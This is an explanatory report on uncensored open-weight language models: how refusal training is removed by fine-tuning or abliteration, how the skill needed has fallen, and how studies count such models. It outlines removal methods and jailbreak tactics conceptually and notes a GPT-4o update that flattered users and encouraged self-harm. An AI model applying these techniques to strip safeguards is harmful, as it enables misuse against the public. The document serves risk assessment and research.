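# Uncensored Open-Weight Models and the Falling Skill Needed to Remove AI Safeguards

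## Safety training in open-weight models and how it is removed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Most companies that build these models also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or working malware. Some of these companies keep the model on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet. Others publish it as a file that anyone can download, run and change. These published models are called open-weight models, and well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anyone who has the file can undo the refusal training and publish the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of text models for this purpose.

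The result is usually called an uncensored model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of such models on public websites, uses the term fairly strictly, for models whose refusal behaviour someone has intentionally removed from the weights. Switching off a filter outside the model does not count. The distinction matters because almost anyone who can run a model can leave out a filter, whereas changing the weights used to take a specialist.

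### Weights and refusal training

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units arranged in layers and connected to one another. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion weights and takes up 60.8 gibibytes, while the smaller takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory.

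Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns from an enormous body of text over weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The result is a base model, which has acquired most of its knowledge but has not been trained to act as an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by showing it sample conversations, then rewarding some of its answers and penalising others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's judgements to train a second model, which then generates the rewards. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and adjusts the weights directly from the recorded preferences.

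Models learn to refuse requests during post-training. If refusals are rewarded whenever a request concerns nerve agents, the weights shift until the model refuses such requests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse using a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. The company also filtered the pre-training text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. This filtering is meant to limit the model's knowledge. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model responds to requests for it, so someone can remove the refusals and still have a useful model.

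### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that serves a model from its own machines has several ways to prevent harm besides refusal training. It can screen requests and answers, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and replace the model overnight. Casper and colleagues give an example of a replacement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main model hub (a website for sharing models). OpenAI warned in the model card at release that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

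Monitoring is the first safeguard lost when a model runs on a private computer, because the model sends no record of its use to anyone. The developer also loses control of external filters and may publish one alongside the weights, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that users can disable it trivially. In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA likewise tell corporate customers that safeguards run by a provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once organisations hold the weights themselves.

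Developers can still patch an open-weight model by publishing a corrected version, but the fix reaches only users who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees they will. People who want the uncorrected version have good reason to keep it.

Copies of a released model cannot be recalled, but a hub can make them harder to find by deleting the model's page. Bengio and colleagues regard deletion as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. It does little to stop a motivated person if someone has already stored a copy or uploaded it elsewhere.

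Refusal training is therefore the main protection included in the downloaded weights, which the user controls. That control is also much of what makes open-weight models valuable. A small team can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, keep confidential records on its own machines, and study the model's flaws without asking permission. Developers have no known way to publish weights that users can adapt in these ways but that reliably resist the removal of refusals. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful changes sufficiently difficult.

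### Jailbreaks and changes to the weights

Many people still get forbidden answers out of language models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The user might put the request in cipher, translate it into a language that was scarce in the training data, or split it into harmless-looking questions asked in separate conversations. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the model will still refuse someone who asks plainly in a new conversation.

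*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a study of altered models on Hugging Face, contrasts jailbreaks with changes to a model's weights. Jailbreaks take expertise to write and providers may patch them, whereas a change to the weights is permanent and the altered model needs no clever prompting. The contrast is a little too simple, since jailbreak prompts also circulate and a user can copy one without understanding it. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded model also keeps working for as long as the user has that copy. The patching Sokhansanj has in mind protects models on a company's servers, where developers train against each newly discovered attack and attackers look for the next.

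A weight change differs from a jailbreak in who has to do the work. Each user of a jailbreak has to find a prompt that works for the request at hand, and may have to try several. A weight change needs only one person to do the technical work and upload the result, which everyone else can then download and run. The skill of the most capable producer therefore matters more than that of the typical user.

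### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests, and others can use it to remove those refusals. If the new examples show an assistant answering requests that the model would have refused, training adjusts the weights to make answering more likely. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, but some techniques need less computing power because they train only a small set of weights and keep the rest fixed. The best known of these is low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

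Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on benign material brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. A business that trains a model on its own documents may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing. The result does not meet 10a Labs' definition of an uncensored model, which requires intent, though the two may look much alike from the outside.

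*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) listed three requirements for fine-tuning a model towards dangerous capabilities: suitable examples, computing power, and technical expertise. Removing refusals requires less, because the examples only need to teach the model to comply. Sokhansanj describes two demonstrations. One team used LoRA to strip most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another used 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected.

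These figures show that removal was cheap. They are often taken as proof that it is also easy, but research teams ran both demonstrations, and the price of the computing does not measure how much they had to know to pick the examples, run the job and notice if it had gone wrong.

### Abliteration

The other main method, abliteration (from "ablation" and "obliteration"), involves no further training. It suppresses refusal by editing a model's weights, and is based on a discovery about how models represent refusal internally.

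While a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a particular pattern of change across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that refusal depended largely on one such direction in each chat model examined. The models ordinarily refused nearly all of a standard set of 100 harmful instructions, but when the direction was suppressed, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. When it was strengthened, they refused harmless requests too. The result is surprising because refusing seems to require some assessment of what a request is about, so one might expect it to be harder to change with a single intervention.

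Later work shows that attributing refusal to a single direction simplifies the mechanism, though the simplification still seems adequate for the safety refusals that producers of uncensored models want to remove. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts, covering safety refusals, incomplete questions, requests beyond a model's abilities and harmless requests that models wrongly turn down. The corresponding directions were distinct, yet strengthening any one of them raised refusals in much the same way. Suppressing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete or unsupported requests. Other studies, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and found that a model may still represent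 a request as harmful internally after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

Abliteration does not require users to assemble examples of compliance and train on them. But before November 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing safeguards took a working knowledge of the internals of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A producer had to load the weights, locate the relevant directions and modify them in Python, or fine-tune on data with the refusals filtered out. Software then automated much of this work.

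10a Labs offers that account as background and does not measure what producers knew. The date may also be too precise. Lin, Li and colleagues had already found ready-made scripts on hosting platforms and judged the barrier "alarmingly low" in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, an August 2025 study of uncensored models in cybercrime. The two accounts are compatible if people needed the knowledge to write the scripts but needed it less to run them.

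### Three kinds of model without refusals

Some models that answer harmful requests never had safeguards to remove. Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, has no built-in moderation mechanism. Lin and colleagues still count it as uncensored because they apply the term to any model that lacks proper filtering and ethical safeguards. It is the most downloaded model in their collection, with over 19 million downloads, but a stricter definition limited to models whose safeguards were removed would exclude it.

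A developer can also build an assistant on such a base and keep refusals out from the start. Lin and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1 on three datasets from which refusals and similar material had been deliberately deleted. The resulting model had no refusal behaviour to remove. Using the same data to fine-tune a model that already refuses would count as removal.

An uncensored model, in the strict sense, is one whose developer trained it to refuse some requests and whose refusals someone later removed by fine-tuning, abliteration, or merging it with another model. It retains roughly the same knowledge as the original, including any gaps the developer left. The size of those gaps depends on how the pre-training text was filtered. Casper and colleagues report that filtering considerably reduced knowledge of biological risks in some experiments but was ineffective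 in gpt-oss.

Training on harmful material is meant to make a model better at producing such content, whereas removing refusals only makes it comply with requests for it. Lin and colleagues call the former toxic training and distinguish it from training on data with the refusals deleted, but they count both under the same heading in their totals. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise mentions together models that people have tuned to perform harmful tasks and models with their safeguards disabled.

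*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, treats disabling safety behaviour and measuring harm as separate steps. OpenAI used its own staff and training systems to train versions of gpt-oss-120b specifically for biological, chemical and cyber tasks, and reported that even these versions stayed below the level it classes as "High" capability. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it concerns a model from August 2025. Still, OpenAI's staff had far more skill than removing refusals requires, and by the company's account they did not produce a highly dangerous model.

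## What it means to say that the skill barrier has collapsed

People who say that removing safeguards no longer takes skill usually compare the experts who once did it with the amateurs who can do it now. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says this was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. He says anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it today. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, makes the more cautious claim that the work has become much easier for the average person. Both men are describing the skill needed to remove the safeguards, which someone who downloads an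 already modified model doesn't need.

### Skill, money and the harmful act

The skill barrier is the knowledge a person needs to obtain and run a model without safeguards. Money and hardware are separate obstacles. An engineer who knows how to remove a model's safeguards may still lack a computer that can load it. Money can, however, make up for missing skill. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to models without safeguards, so its customers need an account instead of a suitable computer and the knowledge to run a model on it.

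The skill needed to carry out a harmful act is also separate. A person who has obtained instructions for making a toxin still has to make it. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tests how models answer requests that a terrorist might make. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, its benchmark grades only what a model provides, not whether anyone could use it. A user who knows no chemistry may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, acknowledges in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that confident nonsense does not help a would-be attacker.

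### Who needs which skill

A producer has to remove the refusals and then check that the model still works. This check is easy to overlook, but it is needed because a damaged model may respond to every request with poor answers.

A redistributor takes the producer's files, compresses them and uploads them in a format that ordinary programs can open. This takes some knowledge of file formats and home computers but none of how refusal works. 10a Labs found that only 24% of producers also redistribute. One of the three busiest redistributors is a student who has uploaded more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the uncensored ones are incidental. Still, 10a Labs argues that application developers cannot in practice use a model at scale until someone has compressed and mirrored it.

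An application builder puts the model inside a program such as a chatbot. The malicious tools that 10a Labs examined were conventional programs whose builders gave them a harmful purpose through prompts, connections to other software and interface design, without further changing the weights. Outsiders can't always tell which of these jobs somebody did. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-described Nazi removed a model's safeguards and sold access to the result as a chatbot for $14.88. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language account of the same research, reports that he started from a model that already lacked them. If Enter.co is right, the case is not evidence of how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards.

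The end user has to find a copy of an uncensored model that fits their machine and run it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that running a model through Python can take some technical sophistication, and that packaged formats for home computers are a common alternative. An application developer can also do this work for the user. 10a Labs found 110 application repositories that mention the messaging service Telegram. Software can run a Telegram account that answers messages, which lets anyone who can send a text message use an uncensored model.

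### The claim as five premises

The worrying version of the claim is about end users who mean harm. It rests on five premises:

1. Others can copy one person's work at almost no cost.
2. A novice can find a copy and run it.
3. Copies stay available.
4. The copies work.
5. Lack of this skill was what held misusers back.

The premise about copying would be false if someone had to remove the model's safeguards again for each user. It also fails when a model's weights have not been released. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. Nobody outside the company can therefore remove that edition's safeguards, but older Qwen models remain in circulation.

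To test whether a novice can run an uncensored model, researchers could give people with no technical background an ordinary laptop, ask them to find and run one, and count how many succeed. If most failed without help, the premise that novices can do this would be doubtful. Download counts cannot replace such a trial, because Hugging Face does not publish them per user and one person may download the same model again on every new machine. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, but it was working with Alice on its tests, so its demonstration is weak evidence about a beginner working alone.

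If a takedown left people unable to find a model, that would count against the premise that copies stay available. One large redistributor, responsible for 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting data. 10a Labs states that copies of the models persist elsewhere, but it does not report how many can still be downloaded. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms. The other two thirds had not reached those platforms and were more exposed to deletion.

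"The copies work" can mean that they comply or that they give competent answers. Compliance is easier to establish. CBS News reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's safety benchmark, while an abliterated version scored about 3. Evidence against the premise would have to come from accuracy tests in which stripped models do markedly worse than the originals. Hadley himself notes that stripping can measurably degrade performance.

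### Whether lack of skill held anyone back

Even if everything said about the uncensored copies is true, misusers may not have been waiting for them. Experts interviewed in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* point out that a would-be terrorist can already find material on bomb-making or 3D-printed guns online fairly easily, without AI.

Hadley answers this objection with a pilot run of the benchmark on 27 models. For each prompt, his organisation ran equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person would have found in a comparable time, and graded the difference between that material and the models' answers. Fifteen models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI adds nothing to a search engine, but it gives much less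 support to the claim about the skill barrier. Only two of the 27 models had lost their safeguards before the test, so at least thirteen of the fifteen gave such answers with their safeguards in place.

Ordinary models also comply more often when users lie about their purpose. In the pilot, changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. In a larger second round, with different models and questions, people posing as researchers would have got an answer in 16.9% of attempts, according to Enter.co. A misuser gains little from an uncensored model for requests that succeed this way, but it helps with requests that a safeguarded model keeps refusing, and the misuser does not have to argue with it.

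Hadley also argues that the objection wrongly assumes that help comes in one decisive disclosure. A model that withholds a recipe can still encourage a lonely person, correct a mistake or resolve a doubt, and this help may add up over a long conversation. That is plausible, but a benchmark based on single answers to single questions cannot show it.

The most direct evidence against the fifth premise would be a fall in the required skill that was not followed by a rise in misuse. Tech Against Terrorism's second report found no use of these models by terrorists or extremist groups apart from one extremist chatbot. But nobody can monitor use on private computers, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a service that keeps logs.

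### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people want a particular model without its safeguards. Only 50 of them (0.5%) can remove the safeguards themselves, but 4,000 (40%), including those 50, can run a copy that someone else has modified. If nobody shares a modified copy, only the 50 can have the uncensored model, but after a single upload all 4,000 can.

If each of the 50 makers independently has a 2% chance of publishing, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one upload is about 64%. If an easier tool raises the number of makers to 500, the chance that nobody publishes falls to about 0.004%.

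| People able to remove the safeguards | Have the model if nobody shares | Chance of at least one upload | Expected number able to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | about 10% | about 390 |
| 50 | 50 | about 64% | about 2,560 |
| 500 | 500 | over 99.99% | about 4,000 |

The last column averages over the two outcomes. With 50 makers, for instance, 4,000 people can use the model if somebody uploads it and 50 if nobody does.

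Without sharing, the easier tool would give the model to 450 more people. With sharing, it makes an upload almost certain, and 3,500 of the 4,000 people who benefit could not have used even the easier tool. Easier tools therefore matter mainly because they make publication more likely and faster. If each maker has a 2% chance of publishing in a given month, 50 makers produce about one upload a month and 500 produce about one every three days.

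Real uploads have also sped up. Enter.co reports that the average wait for an abliterated version of a new model has fallen from more than 24 days in 2024 to under three days now. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures resemble the invented ones only by coincidence. Wider interest in uncensored models could also have shortened the wait, even if the tools had stayed the same.

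The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that far more people can run a copy than can make one. If only 1% could run a download, an upload would raise the number of users only from 50 to 100. The second is that makers succeed or fail independently of one another. Real makers share some obstacles, such as a hub's ban or a model too large for any of them to load, and these can stop 500 people as easily as 50.

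### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Removing a model's safeguards takes some explicit knowledge and some tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down for someone else to follow, and researchers have published the general method. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through practice and cannot fully put into words, like a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong. Sensing that a run has gone wrong, or that a model which now answers everything has also become less capable, is closer to tacit knowledge.

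The reader of a tutorial has to understand it, while a script carries out the steps for someone who may not understand them. With a finished model, the user benefits from the producer's judgement without learning any of it. The skill barrier can therefore fall even if the number of experts doesn't grow, because more people can manage without an expert.

The missing knowledge matters again when a script fails on an unfamiliar model, because the user then needs either experience or an experienced person to ask. Lin and colleagues found that experienced users of uncensored models gave newcomers detailed instructions, scripts and tools on three underground forums. This could mean that written guidance is not enough by itself, or only that helping takes little effort. The study identified 32 relevant listings but did not test what the newcomers could do afterwards, so it does not show which explanation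 is right.

### A new, very large model

The claim is weakest for a very large model on the day its developer publishes the weights. Nobody has altered the model yet, so end users have no uncensored version to download and depend on the producers to make one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, more than twenty times as much as the larger gpt-oss model.

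Hadley wrote that month that nobody outside Moonshot could say how much of K3's protection would survive an attempt to remove it. He reported that removing safeguards gets harder as models grow and that the results are uncertain for the largest models. He also cited experiments that removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so size alone does not prevent removal. But researchers ran those experiments, so the results are little evidence of what a novice could do with an automated tool.

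If only five of the 10,000 people in the invented example had the machines and the experience, the chance of an upload would be about 10%. Better software would barely raise that chance, because it does not supply the machines. If one of the five did publish, hardly any of the 4,000 could load the model at home. Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears once somebody with enough computers offers the stripped model as an online service. That is right, but access would then depend on a few well-equipped operators rather than on anyone with a cheap laptop.

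A copy stripped of its safeguards may also lack the knowledge that a misuser wants. When Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had left cyber-related data out of training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without these limits. The reduction is modest, nobody outside the company has verified it, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. But anyone who wanted to restore the missing knowledge would have to assemble suitable material and train a model of about three trillion parameters on it.

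## How many uncensored models there are, and how they are counted

Nobody keeps a register of uncensored models, so three studies searched for them on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 in August 2025, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 8,608 in October 2025, and 10a Labs counted 12,360 in September 2026. The totals are similar, but the studies counted different things, and all three included thousands of compressed copies. If the copies are excluded, each study suggests there are roughly 3,000 to 4,000 models.

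All three studies relied mainly on what uploaders write about their models, because testing every model on Hugging Face with harmful requests would take too long. Lin and colleagues ruled it out because the site held about 700,000 language models by June 2024 and each takes at least ten minutes to install. One computer would need more than 13 years for the installations alone.

### Finding candidates

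Sokhansanj collected every repository whose name, tags or model card (its description page) contained at least one of 18 search terms. Most of the terms, such as "uncensored" and "decensor", plainly refer to missing safeguards, but others are looser. "Roleplay" matches models made for playing characters in interactive fiction, which may still refuse dangerous requests. "Unlock" and "unsafe" could match a card that contains a phrase like "unlock better reasoning" or a warning that some answers may be unsafe.

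Sokhansanj then filtered out image generators, speech systems and other models that do not write text, and kept the ambiguous cases. The filter checks the type of model in each repository, but not whether anyone removed the model's refusals. On 9 September 2025, this left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site.

Lin and colleagues found 15,732 models by searching for 15 terms, including "NSFW" ("not safe for work") and "lewd". They added 1,566 by searching for the names of 41 well-known open models, and smaller numbers from a directory of uncensored models and from web applications. After removing duplicates, they had 17,104 candidates as of 1 July 2025.

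10a Labs had the longest list, with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones. It also collected everything published by 15 producers already known to be prolific, so their models could enter the pool even if the descriptions contained none of the terms, while an obscure producer's models had to match at least one. The search returned 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. Lin and colleagues' collection includes older models, the earliest from March 2022.

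### Sorting the candidates

Sokhansanj counted everything that passed the filter, whereas 10a Labs had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort each candidate into one of five categories. GPT-5 rejected 5,367 candidates (30.3%) as false positives. The other 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (models made by combining the weights of others) and 178 malicious datasets (collections of training examples). Datasets are not models, so by 10a Labs' own sorting, 12,182 of the repositories are models.

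Keyword searches can pick up models that do not belong in the count. Nearly a third of 10a Labs' candidates did not belong, and the same is probably true of some of Sokhansanj's 8,608. That share could be larger or smaller than a third, because the search terms differed.

Lin and colleagues sorted their candidates by what they were built from. The card for one model in their collection does not mention safeguards, but it shows that the model was fine-tuned from an uncensored one on a dataset known to contain harmful content. A reader would conclude from this that the new model is probably uncensored too. The researchers built a program, UFinder, to draw such conclusions automatically.

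UFinder starts from a graph in which every model and dataset is a point, or node. An arrow runs from each parent to anything made from it by fine-tuning, merging, compression or another method. The program converts each node's description and list of parents into a list of 4,096 numbers, and adds a marker for whether the node is a model or a dataset. The researchers labelled some nodes in advance: 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 models with safeguards and 171 datasets.

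A type of neural network called a graph attention network then works out how much each neighbour should count. It compares the numbers for a node v with those for a neighbour u and produces a score, e(v,u). It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α(v,u) = exp(e(v,u)) / Σ exp(e(v,k)), summed over all neighbours k of v

If a model has two neighbours with scores of 2 and 1, the first gets about 73% of the weight and the second about 27%. The network uses these weights to build a new list of numbers for the node:

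h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u), summed over all neighbours u of v

Here h(u) is the neighbour's list of numbers, and W is a table of numbers that transforms it. Training on the labelled nodes adjusts W and the scoring rule until the predicted labels match the known ones as closely as possible. A final step converts h′(v) into a probability that the model is uncensored, and UFinder assigns the more likely label. It labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 candidates (68%) as uncensored.

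### Evidence that the labels are right

Researchers judge a classifier by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong in the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags. Lin and colleagues measured both for UFinder by repeatedly training it on four fifths of the labelled models and testing it on the rest.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
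|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 82.60% | 74.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B reading the descriptions | 88.29% | 85.43% |
| UFinder | 98.85% | 98.86% |

UFinder put about 28 of the 2,436 labelled models in the wrong class. It classed Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored, though this is a Meta model with safety training whose card carries a disclaimer about risky outputs. It also missed a model with "uncensored" in its name, because the card had no description and listed no parent models.

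These scores are less impressive given where the labels came from. Of the 1,218 uncensored examples, 866 carried an "uncensored" tag, and the other 352 came from the directory of uncensored models. The examples with safeguards came from companies, non-profits and similar organisations whose cards described safety training. The test therefore shows that UFinder can tell self-declared uncensored models from official releases. It gives little evidence of how well UFinder would classify a hobbyist's model that still refuses harmful requests, because the labelled set was not built to include such models.

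Lin and colleagues also tested 84 models labelled uncensored and 22 labelled censored by sending them 55 harmful prompts and searching the answers for 227 common refusal phrases. The uncensored group answered 69.29% of the prompts without any of these phrases, compared with 23.12% for the censored group. The researchers concluded that all 84 were uncensored. The gap is large enough to show that the labels track real behaviour, but the uncensored group still refused about three in ten harmful prompts, so it is uncensored only relative to the other group.

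The sample also supports a weaker conclusion than its size suggests. The researchers drew 12 models at random from each of four production methods, then added the models from which those 48 derived. One of the methods, compression, accounts for 8,647 of the 11,598 models, so 12 random draws represent about three quarters of the total. Even if UFinder had wrongly labelled 22% of the compressed copies, a draw of 12 would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

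10a Labs had GPT-5 sort the candidates once, without comparing its decisions with a human's or measuring precision or recall. The company reports that 21% of the original uncensored models, or about 730, have no metadata indicating how their safeguards were removed. Some of these may be sorting errors and others may be uncensored models with poor descriptions, but there is no way to tell which from the study.

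Sokhansanj tested 20 models, chosen partly because they appeared to be modified, and found that they complied with harmful requests far more often than unmodified ones. The test is good evidence that such models exist and work, but because of how the 20 were chosen, it cannot show what share of the 8,608 had lost their safeguards.

### What counts as uncensored

Lin and colleagues define uncensored models more broadly than 10a Labs does, because they include models that never had safeguards. Including these models barely raises their count of models but greatly raises their count of downloads.

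Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models, less than 0.1% of the list, account for about 85 million of these, or 47%. None of the ten has a name that indicates missing safeguards. Three are Mistral AI's own releases, and four are from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

| Models among the ten most downloaded | Downloads |
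|---|---|
| Three from Mistral AI | 42.5 million |
| Four from EleutherAI | 30.1 million |
| Three from other developers | 12.5 million |

Mistral-7B-v0.1 and EleutherAI's four models are base models, with no refusal training to remove. These five alone account for about 50 million downloads. Most reasons for downloading a base model, such as research or building a customer-service assistant, have nothing to do with avoiding refusals. Lin and colleagues have some grounds for including them, because criminals reportedly built the malicious chatbot WormGPT on one of EleutherAI's models. But their downloads are not a measure of demand for models whose safeguards someone has removed.

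Without the ten, the average falls from 15,461 downloads to about 8,100. Even the lower average overstates a typical model's popularity, since only 7.91% of the collection had more than 10,000 downloads.

Sexual content also complicates the definition. Lin and colleagues found that 3,446 of their models were presented in their own descriptions as suited to sexual or other adult role-play. Developers of ordinary assistants often train them to refuse such requests, so these models may well lack that safeguard, but they might still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Sokhansanj's search for "roleplay" has the same problem to a greater degree, because the word does not even imply adult material. Sokhansanj published data with separate results for each search term, so other researchers could recount without "roleplay", but the article gives only the combined total.

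Counting only the models that carry Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audience" mark gives a much lower total. Of the models Lin and colleagues counted, 1,916 had the mark, or about a sixth.

### Repositories and models

A repository is a single upload page. When a producer publishes an uncensored model and two redistributors publish compressed versions of it, the repository count rises by three for one original model. The count can also be too low, because one repository may hold a model compressed to several sizes. Sokhansanj treats each repository as one model and judges, from inspection, that the exceptions have little effect on the results.

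Compressed copies make up 66% of 10a Labs' total and about 75% of Lin and colleagues'. Sokhansanj did not separate them out, but at least 4,609 of the 8,608 repositories (53.5%) contain files in GGUF, a format designed for running models on home computers. Subtracting the copies gives similar numbers for all three studies:

| Study | Total | Compressed or packaged copies | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
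| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | 8,647 | 2,951 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | at least 4,609 | at most 3,999 |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | 8,164 | 4,196, of which 3,471 are originals |

Some of this agreement is luck, because the studies cover different periods and define "uncensored" differently, and a GGUF file may be the only version a producer published. The remainders are not counts of unique models either, since two producers can separately remove the safeguards from the same Llama model and one producer can publish several revisions. Still, 3,000 to 4,000 is a better estimate than 8,000 to 12,000 of how many distinct uncensored models the studies found.

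The number of compressed copies matters to someone looking for a model that runs on an old laptop, because an uncompressed original may be too large. The number of originals is more useful for judging how much skill it takes to remove safeguards, since 10a Labs' 12,360 repositories do not represent 12,360 successful removals.

The 1,303 accounts Sokhansanj counts include some that only repackage other people's work. 10a Labs separates producers from repackagers and finds at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom published just one uncensored model. The 1,055 figure is the closest available count of people who have removed a model's safeguards and published the result, but it is inexact because one person can run several accounts and a team can share one. It also leaves out anyone who kept the result private.

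### Downloads and users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the study's 8,608 repositories of uncensored models. The true total is higher, because 837 of them had no download data. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single Alibaba model with its safeguards in place, had 38.4 million downloads when Sokhansanj collected the data.

One person can account for many downloads, so neither figure shows how many people downloaded the models. Third parties' uploads also often require no login, so many downloads cannot be traced to an account. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, used internal records that are more precise than the public figures and include at most one download per user, per model, per day. Even under that rule, someone who downloads the same model to a new cloud computer every working day would add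 about 250 downloads a year.

Software also downloads models automatically, without anyone using them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which downloads a small Meta model during its own testing. Such downloads especially inflate the totals for models published before 2023. To reduce this effect, the study counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

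Lin and colleagues applied no such limit, and the EleutherAI models near the top of their list are among the oldest in the collection. Automated traffic may account for many of those 30.1 million downloads, though nobody has measured how many. Like the wide definition, this is a reason not to treat 179 million as a measure of demand for uncensored models.

Download counts can understate use as well. A company that offers an uncensored model as an online service may download it once and serve thousands of customers. People also download models from sites other than Hugging Face, or copy the files from a friend. Sokhansanj considers online services a small gap, having found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. But that check covered a single marketplace in October 2025, and some companies now sell access to uncensored models directly.

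Sokhansanj reports that compressed models drew only 10.1% of tracked downloads, which would be at most about 4.3 million, but also credits a single account with more than 9.2 million. Most of that account's downloads were probably of compressed models, since 10a Labs lists it as the largest redistributor of compressed copies and all seven of its models that Sokhansanj tested were in GGUF format. If so, the two figures cannot both be right. Sokhansanj also inferred compression from labels instead of inspecting the files and describes the results as indicative, so the 10.1% figure is weak evidence that users avoid compressed models.

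*Economies of Open Intelligence* excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face but only 2.4% of all downloads. If uncensored models follow the same pattern, thousands more could be uploaded without much change in how many people use them.

### Models that the searches miss

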